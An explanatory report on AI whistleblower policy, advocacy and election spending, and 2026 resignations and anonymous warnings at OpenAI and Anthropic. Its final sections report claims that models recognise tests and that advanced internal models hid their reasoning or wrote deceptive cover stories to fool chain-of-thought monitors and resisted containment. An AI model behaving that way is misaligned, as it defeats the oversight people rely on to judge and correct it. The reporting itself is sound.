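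The cases are better evidence about the obstacles to speaking up. At least 43% involved fear of retaliation, at least 40% doubt that anyone would act, and at least 47% social pressure. These people all spoke up despite their fears, so the same fears may well be stronger among those who stayed silent.

Beri and Baker knew of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. Theory and evidence from past cases can correct each other. A theory can predict how people would respond to a reward nobody has yet offered, which past cases cannot show, but its predictions depend on assumptions about their motives. If most insiders care mainly about stopping the harm, a model that assumes they care mainly about money will lead to the wrong policy.

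### What an office would need

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large percentage of the resulting penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban without waiting for complaints.
4. Offer witness protection to people who face threats of violence.
5. Accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform.
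6. Protect whistleblowers' identities with strong cybersecurity.
7. Give the office enough staff and money to process tips well.
8. Publicise it through press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust in it, for instance through endorsements by officials and industry leaders.
10. Consider adding a body that advises people who are unsure whether they have grounds to report.

They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, who might know about chip smuggling or breaches of an international agreement.

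The recommendation on staffing has the best evidence behind it. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, and one legal scholar estimated that only 30 to 50 people sift them. That is at least 500 tips per person each year, or two every working day. An AI office would receive far fewer tips, because the industry employs far fewer people, but each could take much longer to assess. Someone would have to understand the engineer's test results well enough to judge whether a handful of dangerous runs was noise.

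The advice body might help a prospective whistleblower more than anything else on the list. At least a third of the whistleblowers in the sample had a grudge, and a grudge can make weak evidence look strong. An adviser with no stake in the company could tell her within a day whether she had reasonable grounds, and a quick "no" would also keep a bad tip from reaching the office.

Congress would have to decide where to put the office. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the House draft would write into law, would have the technical staff. But the draft would also make the center responsible for speeding up AI adoption, and officials with that job may not welcome a tip that could delay a major release. An office inside the center would need its own director and budget, and the power to demand documents from companies.

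### Paying whistleblowers

Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a share of penalties similar to the SEC's 10–30%, or higher. California's maximum penalty for breaking a safety framework is $1 million, so a reward at the SEC's rates would be $100,000 to $300,000. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. If an insider in his position thought her tip had a one in four chance of succeeding, the reward would be worth $25,000 to $75,000 to her on average. Under the SEC's rules, she would get nothing, because they require penalties of more than $1 million.

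Raising the percentage would not make up the difference, because a reward has to be smaller than the penalty. Otherwise, an employee and her company could break the law together, collect the reward and share the profit. So no share of a $1 million penalty can make up for losing $2 million. Covering that loss would require a penalty of $20 million at a 10% reward rate, or about $6.7 million at 30%.

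Penalties could reach that size under the House draft, which treats each day of a continuing violation of its audit rules as a separate violation. The draft offers no rewards, but with penalties of $1 million a day, a 10% reward would equal Kokotajlo's equity after 20 days, and a 30% reward would equal it after a week. Grassley's bill offers no rewards either. Luskin explains that Congress usually adds rewards only when it sets standards for a whole industry.

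Rewards seem to bring in information. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments in which payment made people more likely to report. Luskin notes that whistleblowers' tips led the government to recover nearly $53 billion in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023, about 70% of the total recovered. Only five of the 30 whistleblowers hoped for money from outside their organisations, but this is weak evidence against rewards, since only four used a legal process that could have paid them.

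The first argument against rewards is that they encourage bad tips, because an employee with a weak case has more reason to report it when success could make her rich. Beri and Baker reply that false tips matter little as long as they rarely succeed. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $5 million and the penalty is $20 million. If the office punishes 40% of companies that skip the test and 5% of those that run it, skipping it adds $7 million to the expected penalty, so the company should run the test. If the office instead punishes 20% of companies that run the test, skipping it adds only $4 million, so the company saves money by skipping it.

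This reply works better for fraud than for AI, because an investigator can check a company's accounts against its bank records, but no similar record shows whether a model was too dangerous to release. It also ignores the work of sorting the tips. In 2024 the SEC received nearly 25,000 tips and gave awards to 47 people.

Basing the reward on a percentage of the penalty also gives an opportunist a reason to wait. When the penalty grows by $1 million a day, each day of silence adds $100,000 to $300,000 to the reward while the public stays exposed. An AI office would need to reduce the reward when a whistleblower delays reporting, as the SEC can.

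Payment might also weaken the moral motive that appeared in nearly every case. Beri and Baker report that experiments conflict on this, but they conclude that the benefits of rewards still outweigh the drawbacks. A reward could also make a warning less convincing to colleagues and the public, who would have had less reason to believe Kokotajlo if he had stood to gain a fortune. The loss of credibility matters less when an investigator can check the evidence.

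Companies might use a generous reward scheme as an excuse to refuse auditors, so Beri and Baker suggest introducing it gradually. They also suggest that auditors, who already have good reason to report wrongdoing, might not need the same rewards as others. Congress would then have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to an engineer whose job is to find dangerous behaviour.

Rewards suit reports of concealed incidents and false statements, where a whistleblower can receive a share of the penalty for a proven violation. An insider who correctly warned of a danger would receive nothing if the company had broken no law, because it would owe no penalty. A fund that replaced her lost salary and equity would help her more, and Congress could finance it with a levy on frontier developers. The fund would compensate her for a reasonable warning even if the disaster never came, so its managers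 would have to judge whether the warning was reasonable given what she knew at the time.

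## How advocacy groups campaign and how the industry answers, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, a month before Senator Grassley introduced his whistleblower bill, former OpenAI employees tried to influence the company in two ways that required no new law. Twelve asked a federal judge to consider their views in Elon Musk's lawsuit, and ten signed a letter to the state officials who supervise charities. Both groups wanted OpenAI's non-profit board to keep control of its business.

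Encode AI, which also co-sponsored California's SB 53, helped with the letter. It works on specific bills and court cases, and asks for rules that companies could meet while still building frontier models. PauseAI holds demonstrations and ControlAI mostly meets legislators in private, but both want governments to stop some frontier model development. The Future of Life Institute grades companies, organises open letters and sends its leaders to testify.

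### The former employees' court brief

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and raised $130.5 million in donations. It needed far more, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors. The non-profit controlled the subsidiary and was entitled to any profits above a cap. In 2024 OpenAI began planning to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public goal. Under the first plan, the non-profit would have given up control, received shares in the new company and spent its wealth on charity in fields such as health care and education.

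OpenAI said it needed the change to compete, telling a court that every significant rival could offer investors and staff ordinary shares. Some of its own investors had negotiated the right to get their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its structure. Investors had also reportedly balked at the non-profit's power after the board briefly dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*.

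The Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed the former employees' brief on 11 April, as Goldman reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (2025). The former employees accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. According to The Decoder, they also alleged that the company had used non-profit control as a recruiting tool, particularly with people who worried about AI safety. Because they had been recruited themselves, they could describe how OpenAI used its charter to win people over, which outsiders could not learn from reading the charter.

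The former employees were especially concerned about a clause in the charter that commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argued that shareholders in control of the company would want it to keep competing instead, perhaps by cutting corners on safety.

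The judge refused to accept the former employees' brief. According to the order, quoted in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, it "contains factual assertions and does not assist the Court's understanding" of the legal issues. The judge was deciding whether to dismiss some of the claims, a stage at which courts generally take the facts in the complaint as given. The brief was rejected partly because it offered the former employees' first-hand knowledge, which was also the best reason to read it. The same court had earlier accepted a brief from Encode when considering whether to halt the restructuring while the case went on, and the timing may explain the different outcome.

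### The letter to the attorneys general

OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and held its charitable assets in California, so the attorneys general of both states could enforce its charitable purpose. They could investigate facts as well as argue about law. The letter to them, dated 17 April, had more than 30 signatories. Fortune counted nine former OpenAI employees among them, but the version on the coalition's website, Not for Private Gain (2025), lists ten, including Daniel Kokotajlo. Other signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Margaret Mitchell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and several law professors.

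The signatories asked the attorneys general to stop the restructuring and to put 13 questions to OpenAI. Altman had testified to Congress in May 2023 that the company's structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and one question was what had changed by September 2024. The signatories also asked whether the board had formally approved a funding round in which some of the money depended on the restructuring, and what it knew at the time.

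Most of the letter's evidence was already public, so the former employees contributed mainly their credibility. Nisan Stiennon, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020, said in a statement carried by NBC DFW that the company "may one day build technology that could get us all killed". Some of the public evidence had come from earlier insiders. The signatories cited OpenAI's rushed testing and exit agreements to show that it could not be trusted to put safety first, and the public had learned about both in 2024 because current and former employees talked to reporters.

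The signatories mainly argued that no sale price could compensate the non-profit for losing control of OpenAI. They imagined a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology that owned the Manhattan Project in 1943 and sold it to fund other good works. The comparison is strong if OpenAI stays at the frontier. But if investors left because of the non-profit's powers, the non-profit might end up controlling a company that no longer mattered much.

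The signatories replied that competitive advantage serves the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI first. If another careful developer is ahead, the charter commits OpenAI to helping it. This is a good answer to the charge that they ignored competition, but it would do little to reassure a board that thought all its rivals were more reckless.

OpenAI responded that any change would be "in service of ensuring the broader public can benefit from AI", MarketBeat reported, and compared its plan to the structures of Anthropic and Musk's xAI. That comparison does not fully answer the signatories' objection. They accepted that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly, but objected that OpenAI had raised money and recruited staff as a charity with stricter duties and now wanted to drop those duties.

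### What OpenAI conceded in May

On 5 May, 18 days after the date on the letter, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would retain control. According to Lawfare, OpenAI said it had decided this "after hearing from civic leaders". The letter probably helped, but nobody outside the company can say how much. OpenAI had other reasons to compromise, since Musk was suing to stop the restructuring and the two attorneys general could still block it.

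Five members of the coalition, including former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and Nathan Calvin of Encode, wrote to the attorneys general again that month. Not for Private Gain's follow-up letter compares the new plan with the old one on six safeguards. Because OpenAI had published few details, the five judged what Delaware law would require by default.

| Safeguard | Existing structure | First plan | Plan of 5 May |
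|---|---|---|---|
| The charitable purpose comes before profit | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a duty to the mission that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped | Yes | Reportedly no | No |
| Most board members are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the non-profit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safer project | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

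The first two safeguards could fail even if the non-profit kept control. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would make it safer but cost shareholders $1 billion. Under the subsidiary's existing operating agreement, its duty to the mission takes precedence over profit, so its managers should accept the delay if the mission requires it. The directors of a public benefit corporation would only have to balance the mission against profit, and might decide that $1 billion was too much. The non-profit could perhaps replace them, but the new directors would have the same legal duty and might feel bound to make the same choice.

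The attorneys general could not easily step in either, because they supervise the charity but not the directors of a company in which it owns shares. Under Delaware law, only significant shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its public goal, and shareholders who stand to gain $1 billion are unlikely to do so. According to the follow-up letter, no such case had appeared in more than a decade.

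The coalition therefore asked for two changes. It wanted the new company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission above all other interests, and it wanted the non-profit to keep at least its existing powers, including the power to fire directors and executives. If OpenAI refused the second change, the coalition wanted another independent body to be able to enforce the mission. These requests were more practical than the April demand to halt the restructuring, because OpenAI could have met them and still issued ordinary shares.

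OpenAI defended its revised plan in a letter to California's attorney general on 15 May 2025. The coalition's follow-up letter came five months before the final settlement in October, so it records what the coalition had won and still wanted at that point, not its view of the terms the attorneys general eventually accepted.

### Briefing legislators

ControlAI has tried to persuade legislators to establish legal power over the development of superintelligence. No official had power over it comparable to what two attorneys general already had over OpenAI's charitable mission. ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries, and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States.

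Its largest campaign is in Britain. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an outside assessment, found that 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's campaign statement by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Lords and the Commons, where about 46 members, or 7% of the House, had signed. The group had approached almost all of the signatories without any earlier connection to them.

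The assessment also allows a rough comparison of meetings and emails. ControlAI got its 125 signatures from just over 160 meetings, or about 1.3 meetings per signature. Its British subscribers, roughly a quarter of a mailing list of more than 200,000, also sent legislators over 10,000 emails. The assessment attributes only five to ten signatures to these emails, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent.

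An hour with a legislator thus seems to achieve far more than a thousand messages from constituents. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the emails, since an MP who has received 20 of them may be more willing to take the meeting, and ControlAI thinks they helped in this way. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes slow growth until ControlAI had 40 or 50 supporters, who then started introducing it to colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

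It is less clear whether the signatories would support a ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". A legislator can agree with this without wanting to prohibit anything. The former AI minister Viscount Camrose signed the statement, for example, but his signature alone does not show that he would vote for a ban.

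ControlAI went further by drafting an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the Commons as a private member's bill. Such bills rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. An amendment tabled in the Commons had a better chance of a vote. According to the assessment, it was the first proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a national security threat, though the Commons had not yet considered it in May. By July, the Labour peer Luciana Berger was leading the effort in the House of Lords, as Ahmed reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026).

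More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators backed a call for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. ControlAI also says that its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings in Canada, where its staff testified along with Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Like its claim about the Bletchley summit, this is the group's own account of its influence, but it is more plausible because ControlAI had been briefing Canadian legislators and the committee chose to hear from its staff.

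ControlAI is good at getting legislators to discuss superintelligence but has not yet shown that it can get them to legislate. Legislation may take longer because governments usually control the parliamentary timetable in both countries, so a group that has won over a few dozen backbenchers still has to persuade ministers.

### Money for and against regulation

In the United States, both sides have also tried to change who sits in Congress, mainly through super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws such as SB 53. By April 2026, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes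 shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The network borrowed its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how a crypto committee called Fairshake built up a huge fund before the 2024 elections, then used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward friendly ones in both parties. If the strategy works, a legislator may drop a bill because a colleague was punished, and the industry need not spend any money on that legislator's own race.

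Public First appeared a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, aim to make the industry's money a liability for the candidates who benefit from it. The table is based mainly on *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics published after the November elections.

| Network | Main backers | Approach | Results in November 2026 |
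|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Back candidates in both parties who favour light regulation | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Back candidates in both parties who favour binding rules | Its Democrats won; four of five named Republicans lost |
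| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | Oppose candidates it considers close to the industry | All five targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Led by the Democratic strategists Rob Flaherty and Karthik Ganapathy | Oppose candidates it considers close to the industry | All six targets lost |

Committees that favour regulation spent $44.4 million, while pro-industry committees spent $27.9 million, according to a tracker that Gage cites. The biggest known donor on the pro-regulation side is Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, which gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit at the centre of the network. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the money from being used on elections. The gift may still have helped candidates indirectly, because the non-profit could use it for staff and issue campaigns and spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

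Safety advocates disagree about relying on an ally such as Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. Advocates who hold the second view can accept Anthropic's money more easily.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

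The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act and was running for a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him in the June primary and Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts the support from three AI-focused committees at nearly $19 million. On either count, his supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents, but he came second.

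If Leading the Future wanted to show that sponsoring a safety law can end a career, its $8 million campaign against Bores partly succeeded. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety, and the network's spending made Bores famous. Bores told a reporter that the result had shown AI, which people had thought of as a minor political issue, to be a leading one.

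The race is not evidence that the other side's spending works either. Public First spent more on Bores than on any other candidate and lost. In late June, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return for their spending across 35 elections. An observer it quoted said Bores's race was the only one of the 35 that both camps had contested.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became more cautious. It had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but put most of its later spending into seats its candidates were almost certain to win. A week before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics of the industry told him the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. The committees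 may also have favoured safe candidates because a donation to one buys some goodwill from a future member of Congress whatever voters think of AI, while money spent on a close race may buy nothing.

The advertisements suggest that the committees did not expect campaigning on AI to win votes. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having "fought back against MAGA", President Trump's political movement, while an advertisement from the same network promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Neither advertisement mentioned what the sponsors wanted from Congress.

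### The November results

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate election, where it supported the Republican Darline Graham, than on any other competitive race. It spent $4.8 million according to press accounts, or $3.2 million according to the federal records that Gage cites. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Republicans the network backed in Montana and North Carolina also lost. Altman, whose company's president had helped fund the network, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

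White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found a similar pattern in the two industries' combined spending. Crypto and AI committees backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. Across the 12 races, they spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning sides. Much of this money came from crypto committees, so the totals are weak evidence about AI committees alone.

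The committees that favour regulation appeared to do much better. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who won a House seat in San Francisco. Brad Carson of Public First said that "we showed our might". Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten different candidates between them, and all ten lost, including Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed.

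Public First's own results are the best reason to doubt this. The network backed candidates from both parties who favoured AI safety rules. All four Democrats that Gage lists won, but four of the five Republicans lost. If the network's money or message had decided races, the Republicans should have done about as well as the Democrats. In one Florida district, the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican.

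Gage names 13 general election candidates backed by Public First or Leading the Future in these races. One of them, Wiener, ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was nearly certain to win. Someone who knew nothing about AI and guessed that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right about 11 of the other 12. The exception was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and nine of the ten candidates targeted by the two smaller groups were Republicans. Results in a wave like that are correlated, so the ten defeats provide much less evidence than ten independent defeats would.

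In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living. Voters could choose several factors, and some who called AI a major factor might have voted the same way without it.

Local ballot measures on data centres are clearer evidence than candidate elections, because people voted on the issue itself. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. But people may vote against a data centre because of concerns about electricity bills, noise or farmland, so safety campaigners can't safely assume they all support testing rules for frontier models, let alone a ban on superintelligence.

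Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028. Its critics also plan to continue. A legislator considering a bill like SB 53 can now expect both attacks and support from well-funded groups. In New York, where such an attack took place, the winner did not oppose regulation.

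## Resignations and anonymous warnings in 2026 and what followed

In 2026, insiders at AI companies resigned, signed letters and talked to reporters in the months before the November US elections. Most of these protests reached few people outside the industry, but one resignation in September drew a very large audience. Within a week, several members of Congress, President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive had spoken publicly about the danger described in it.

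### January to April

In January, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the safety executive who had objected to a planned erotic feature in ChatGPT and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, an allegation she denies.

Beiermeister presumably knew first-hand how OpenAI planned to keep children away from the feature. Her fear that children would come to harm was an unusually testable forecast, because once a company launches such a feature, researchers can pose as 14-year-olds and count how often they get in. Outsiders cannot check why she lost her job, because the evidence is in personnel records and private conversations between managers. SB 53 would probably not have protected her, since its list of catastrophic risks does not include this kind of harm.

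In mid-February, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers responsible for safety guardrails at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the past week. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic that month. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal technology blog, says his announcement reached about 1 million people or accounts on X. The post describes it as the same warning that Jan Leike gave when he left OpenAI in 2024, which was too general for outsiders to check.

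Other employees protested against military work. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Employees at other AI companies signed letters about the dispute, and in April more than 600 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work.

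The Google letter revealed no hidden practice. Its argument about secrecy was a prediction, and staff could never check whether it came true. Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, and at least one DeepMind employee resigned over it.

Anthropic was refusing to change its position on military use, but the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* reported that the company had recently removed a core safety commitment.

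### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He posted them on the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, California time. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the date as 9 September, probably because it was already that day in Europe.

Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, mostly at OpenAI. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months. paddo repeats a report that he joined in July, which would mean he was there for about two months. Coxon's own figure fits better, because he said that equity takes six months to vest and he left two months before his would have vested. He still holds equity in OpenAI,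 but that gave him no obvious reason to speak out, since he accused both companies.

Besides warning about extinction, Coxon wrote in his posts that Anthropic understood the stakes but was racing because it thought nobody else would act responsibly. He suggested that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He complained that the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not accuse either company of faking that work.

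The next day he told Mills it was "just a daily fact" that models recognise when people are testing them. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, gave a similar warning that month, according to NV's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026).

| Coxon's claim | Basis | How far outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Models recognise tests | His own work with them | Fairly easily, if companies share test records |
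| Executives express more fear in private than to the press | Apparently what he heard at work | Only through other people who heard them |
| Neither company is acting responsibly | His judgement | Partly; people disagree about what responsible conduct requires |
| Competition will make companies skip steps in oversight | Forecast | Later, if auditors or insiders find skipped steps |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Forecast | Not in time to be useful |

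The claim about tests is the most useful to a regulator. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave after release. An inspector could ask how often a model mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested, and whether it behaved differently in those cases.

Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Axios called him a whistleblower, but under Near and Miceli's definition he was one only if racing to build superintelligence is an illegitimate practice; otherwise his resignation was a protest. He reported no skipped test or concealed incident, so California's Attorney General would have had little to investigate if Coxon had gone to him instead.

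### What his colleagues and employers said

*'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported that two current Anthropic employees had publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%, and Samuel Marks called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". paddo adds a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, and two OpenAI safety staff who said in a personal capacity that AI companies should slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

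These replies are good evidence that serious people inside the companies hold the beliefs Coxon attributed to them, but much weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. The researchers know one another's arguments and work on similar models, so their views are not independent.

Anthropic officially told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had called for slower development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

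Amodei accepted much of Coxon's account of the problem but not his solution. Coxon thought that a private company should not be making these decisions, while under Amodei's plan Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. On 13 September, paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". It was too early to tell, and Anthropic did later delay a model, although there is no evidence that it did so because of Coxon.

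### Attention and opinion after September

The Associated Press reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The figure probably refers to views, and X can count two views from one person who sees a post on a laptop and then on a phone. Mills reported over 115 million views on 9 September, and paddo found 169 million four days later. Leike's resignation had reached 6 million.

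Seniority cannot explain the difference, since Leike had led a research team and Coxon had not. paddo attributes it to Coxon's colleagues confirming what he said, whereas companies had met earlier resignations with silence. The companies were not entirely silent, since Sam Altman publicly conceded that Leike was right that OpenAI had more to do. But Hubinger went further than Altman, saying that AI had a better than one in ten chance of killing everyone. His reply was public within hours, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the original post.

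Coxon also had some help with publicity, so his audience was not entirely spontaneous. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with him 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Giving a newspaper advance notice is normal for someone who wants to be heard, and it does not undermine what he said.

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, partly because chief executives called for a slowdown. Polls show less sign that people changed their minds. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. This is the most useful comparison available because the same pollster asked before and after the resignation,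 though a question about daily life may not capture a change in people's fear of extinction.

Quinnipiac also found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Many people already had this fear in 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The 20-point difference does not show that fear grew, because people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely.

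A poll from early summer suggests that public urgency had been missing. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely without naming AI as a top issue. Only about one in 13 of the voters who expected extinction treated AI as a top issue, not much more than the one in 18 among everybody else.

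Many voters already believed the warning but paid it little attention. An event that drew more attention to AI risk could therefore affect politics without changing anyone's beliefs. Measuring this properly would require repeating the June question, because the November exit poll asked a different question and let voters choose several factors.

Some polls found growing worry, but it differed by party and ideology. In a poll of 18 to 21 September, described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from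 45% to 44%. Because this change took place over three years, one resignation can explain little of it.

Opinion on regulation was less divided. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters wanted stricter rules for AI. The poll also found that 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, according to 商傳媒's Chinese-language report *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

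The public's main worries also differed from Coxon's. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62% worried it might escape control and endanger humanity. Quinnipiac found that 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. 30% said companies should stop until somebody could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, which is close to what Coxon suggested, and 47% said they should slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, acknowledged that AI was not most Americans' greatest concern and said it should not be.

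### The anonymous warnings in November

The next large disclosure came on 24 November, when *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported staff fears about unreleased models, citing more than two dozen anonymous sources. Gary Marcus then relayed these fears.

Developers often have a model write out its reasoning before it acts, so that a monitor can catch it planning to break a rule. The most concrete claim sources made to Mills was that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the monitor. They also said that models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

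Mills does not show which of her sources, if any, saw this behaviour first-hand, so readers cannot tell whether the claim comes from a tester who studied the records or a colleague who heard about them in a meeting. Other public evidence makes the claim more believable. Coxon and Selsam had both described models that recognise tests, and Hiscott and Hendrycks had reported concerns that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, was harder to monitor for misbehaviour.

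Other parts of the report were forecasts. One researcher said that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and employees feared that executives they knew would choose profits over safety. The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the technical problems were fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

The report doesn't show how many employees share these fears. The two companies have thousands of staff, and people who talk to reporters are more likely to be worried than those who don't. Two dozen sources are enough to show that a serious argument was going on, but they could be a small minority or speak for most of their colleagues. An anonymous staff survey would show how widely the fears are shared.

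OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that employees are frightened.

Anthropic's first point is a good one. Mills reports that some sources wanted frontier models to stay inside the companies, but an unreleased model caused the summer's best-known security incident. Keeping models internal would also leave outsiders with less to test. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send California officials regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public has no right to see those summaries.

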